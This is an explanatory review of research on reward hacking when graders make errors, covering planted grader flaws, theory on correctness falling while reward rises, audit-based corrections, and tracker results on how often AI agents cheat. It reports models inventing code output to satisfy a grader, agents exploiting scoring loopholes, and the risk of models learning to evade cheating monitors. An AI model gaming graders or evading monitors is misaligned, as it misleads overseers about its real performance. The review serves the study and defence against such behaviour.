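In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond to exploitable errors. The models learned to add and subtract chains of decimals such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. This task has an exact grader, so the researchers could plant errors in the grading and still track true accuracy. The table combines their results with accuracy figures from Gupta and Joshi.

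| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | Reaches 85.6% |
| Random errors at moderate rates | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Levels off too low |
| Accepts every response containing "Certainly" | Levels off at 64.3% |
| Accepts every response containing "python" | Collapses to 0.6% |

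The systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the models stopped using the rejected format, and from then on the grader was accurate. With the grader that accepted close answers, the false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every response in a group then received the same reward, so there was nothing left to learn from.

The two keywords had different effects because the models answered differently when they used each one. They put "Certainly" in front of mostly correct calculations. When they used "python", they wrote code that they could not run and made up its output. The grader rewarded these answers, so training replaced real arithmetic with invented results.

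The damage roughly followed the trigger's advantage (how much more reward responses with the trigger earn than ordinary ones) multiplied by how often the trigger appeared at the start. This fits how policy gradient methods work, since they push on a response by its probability times its advantage. Suppose ordinary responses earn 0.6 on average and responses with the trigger are never correct. If the grader accepts all responses with the trigger, they earn 1 and have an advantage of about 0.4. If it accepts only half, they earn 0.5 on average, and training makes them rarer. In the experiments, the models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

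A low error rate before training is weak evidence of safety, because errors that are rare at first may still do damage later, as with responses that a learned reward model overrates. Egashira and colleagues found a case where removing some errors made the outcome worse. Accuracy levelled off when the grader accepted wrong answers on both sides of the correct one, but collapsed when it accepted them on only one side. A likely reason is that the policy's safest aim is the middle of the accepted range, which is the correct answer when the errors are on both sides but a wrong answer when they are on one.

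### Errors in existing graders

Similar failures occur without planted errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that learned to give the same contentless output 94% of the time because a language model judge accepted it. In another experiment, 5 of 10 training runs on competition mathematics collapsed after the policy found a weakness in its judge. A rule-based grader also failed on a set of logic problems, where the observed and true rewards began to separate after about 250 steps and differed by 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500.

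Systematic false positives do not always cause a collapse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied the false positives that already existed in a published set of unit tests. Gupta and Joshi report that these errors raised the reward during training by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.20. This is probably because each gap in the tests was specific to one problem, so the policy could not learn a way to exploit it across problems.

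Such gaps are common. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites Rajan's audit of two widely used collections of software repair tasks, in which at least a quarter of the audited tasks accepted an incorrect patch.

### When reward rises while correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this kind of training makes a model worse. They assume that the grader stays fixed and accepts every correct answer, but also accepts some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Let g be the probability that the policy gives a correct answer and h the probability that it gives an accepted wrong one. The average reward is the acceptance rate p = g + h. If q = h/p is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, then g = p × (1 − q), and over a short stretch of training

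change in g = (1 − q) × change in p − p × change in q.

Correctness falls when the second term is larger than the first. For example, suppose acceptance rises from 70% to 80%. If the wrong share rises from 40% to 45%, correctness rises from 42% to 44%. If the wrong share rises to 50% instead, correctness falls to 40%, but the reward is the same.

To see what drives the wrong share, let s_G, s_H and s_N be the average scores of correct, accepted wrong and rejected answers. A group's average score is the direction in parameter space that makes answers from that group more likely. The log of h/g rises fastest in the direction s_H − s_G, while training moves the parameters in the direction that raises p. That direction is

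p × (1 − p) × [ (s_G − s_N) + q × (s_H − s_G) ].

Multiplying the two directions together gives the rate at which log(h/g) changes:

p × (1 − p) × [ (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² ].

Moya and colleagues call the first term in the brackets correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted wrong answers over correct ones. It can also be negative, in which case it holds the accepted wrong answers back. The second term, hack bias, is never negative, because wrong answers that the grader already accepts contribute to the update in proportion to their share. A larger share therefore tends to lead to further growth.

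They tested this in a simulated task with eight prompts, where they could calculate every gradient exactly. The policy began with an acceptance rate of two thirds. The table gives the initial values of the two terms, calculated from their formulas.

| Initial wrong share | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Rose |
| 30% | −1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | Rose, then fell |
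| 50% | −1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Fell |

The reward rose in all three cases. With an initial wrong share of 30%, the gain from higher acceptance at first outweighed the shift towards wrong answers, but the hack bias kept growing.

These results assume exact gradients and very small steps, and they apply only to the current policy. The scores change as the policy learns, so a positive sum now does not guarantee that the wrong share will keep rising.

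### Two versions of the truth, one training record

Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone isn't enough for a developer to detect the problem, even if it includes every prompt, response, reward, gradient and set of parameters. This is because two different versions of the truth can produce exactly the same record.

Two versions of a training run can differ only in whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. If both start from the same parameters and use the same random choices, the policy receives the same prompt and writes the same response in each. The grader gives the same verdict because it does not depend on which version is true. The update is therefore the same, and so is every later step. An alarm based on the training record goes off equally often in both versions, so its detection rate equals its false alarm rate.

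Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't help identify which ones. If the policy gives both correct answers and accepted wrong answers, swapping the correct and wrong labels on all the accepted answers leaves the record unchanged. A method that labels a particular accepted answer from the record therefore gives it the same label before and after the swap, and that label is wrong in one of the two cases. The method's error probabilities in the two cases add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

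The swap also means that no repair is guaranteed to work, because an update that makes wrong answers rarer in one version makes correct answers rarer in the other. A KL penalty also can't guarantee a repair, because it limits how far the probability of accepted wrong answers can move from its starting value (a divergence of 0.02 allows a change of at most 10 percentage points), but not whether that probability rises or falls.

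The argument resembles the mirrored worlds of Everitt and colleagues, but it applies even when the grader never rejects a correct answer.

The proofs depend on the assumption that nobody knows anything about correctness beyond the grader's verdicts. They allow every possible labelling of the accepted answers, including one in which 2 + 2 = 5 is correct. Real developers know more. Anyone who read the responses from the "python" experiment and checked the sums would notice that the results were invented. Someone who knows how learning normally progresses would also be suspicious of a sudden jump in reward or thousands of identical answers. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge can rule out one of the two versions, in which case the impossibility no longer holds. The proofs therefore don't rule out detection, but it has to use information from outside the rewards, which is hardest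 to get on tasks where people struggle to judge the answers themselves.

The other assumptions matter less for the impossibility proofs. If the grader also rejects some correct answers, more versions of the truth are possible, including the original pair. The proofs do need a fixed grader. If a developer adds tests during training, the new verdicts might distinguish two versions that the old ones could not.

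### Correcting the policy with audits

An audit reliably checks whether an accepted answer is correct. If two hypotheses about which answers are correct disagree on that answer, the audit rules one of them out, so even a few audits can reveal a problem. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong answer.

Moya and colleagues also use audits to change the training update:

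1. From the audited answers, they estimate the direction that makes accepted wrong answers more likely. If they audit a quarter of the accepted answers, each wrong answer they find counts four times, which keeps the estimate right on average but makes it noisier.
2. They remove the part of this direction that would change the overall acceptance rate.
3. They subtract what remains from the ordinary update.

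The second step protects correct answers. Since p = g + h, a correction that leaves p unchanged must add to g whatever it takes from h. Moya and colleagues prove that the correction lowers h and raises g whenever it is stronger than the rewards' push towards wrong answers. The proof assumes exact gradients and accurate audits that cover all the wrong answers the policy gives.

They tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model that had to convert six digits into a 12-digit answer by fixed rules. The grader checked only the last two digits. Before reinforcement learning, the model had trained on a mixture of correct answers, wrong answers that the grader would accept, and answers it would reject. The table gives percentages of all responses to test prompts after 20 rounds of training, averaged over five runs.

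| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| GRPO alone | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| With correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.9 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| With correction, half audited | 99.1 | 93.9 | 5.2 |
| With correction, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 95.2 | 4.4 |

The acceptance rates after training are almost identical, but nearly all of the accepted answers are wrong in one row and correct in the others. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers kept about 97% of the gain in correctness and took 72 audits per run on average, compared with 293 for auditing all of them.

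The second step mainly affected the speed of learning. With full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts after five rounds was 85.0% with this step and 65.6% without it. By the end, the simpler correction without this step was slightly ahead, at 98.4% compared with 97.2%.

This is a favourable test because the task is tiny, the audits are never wrong and the model already gave correct answers 30% of the time. Moya and colleagues also did not compare their method with using the audit results directly as rewards. When every accepted answer is audited, using the results this way would amount to ordinary training with a perfect grader. The results with partial audits are more useful, but on a real task each audit might take an expert an hour, and the expert could be mistaken or misled.

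### Rewards that the agent cannot perceive

So far, the agent has received a reward at every step or for every answer, even if that reward was wrong. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) considers agents that do not perceive the reward at all. One example is a donor who pays for malaria prevention in another country and may never see whether it saved a life.

Some problems of this kind are impossible to learn. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, but the two states look identical. If either action is equally likely to be the good one, every policy earns an average of 0.5 per round, no matter how much experience the agent has, while an agent that knew the good action would earn 1.

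Kosoy therefore requires the reward to depend on something the agent could in principle find out, such as how the environment would respond to a series of actions. Kosoy proves that for such rewards, there is always an experiment that estimates the current reward correctly on average. For example, a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight may not know which metal is heavier. It can see each ball clearly without knowing whether it has sorted it correctly, but it could find out by weighing the balls.

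Asking a person a question can serve as such an experiment. In the problem with two identical-looking states, one accurate answer about which state the agent is in would reveal the better action for all later rounds. The answer would also break the symmetry in Moya and colleagues' proofs, because it depends on the truth and not on the grader's verdict. But if the person is systematically wrong, the agent will learn the wrong action.

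Experiments and questions take time away from earning reward. Kosoy's regret bound covers tasks in which the agent sees the state but has to work out its reward. Ignoring logarithms and other factors, the bound grows as T^(2/3) over T rounds, compared with √T when the agent perceives the reward. A rough calculation gives the same rate. If the agent spends n rounds on experiments, it loses up to n in reward, and the remaining uncertainty of about 1/√n loses it up to T/√n over the other rounds. The two losses are equal when n = T^(2/3), or about 10,000 rounds of experiments in a million.

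### How often current agents cheat

Training rewards can't be relied on to reveal cheating, so outside testers build tasks in which they can recognise it. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which tests, among other things, how often AI agents exploit a scoring loophole without completing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of any model tested, and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. At the high end, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

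Even the lowest rate adds up, because agents meet such opportunities many times a day. At 0.8% per opportunity, an agent with 100 independent opportunities would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The next lowest rate was 39%. CheatBench co-author Mantas Mazeika warns that training may also teach models to evade monitors that look for cheating.
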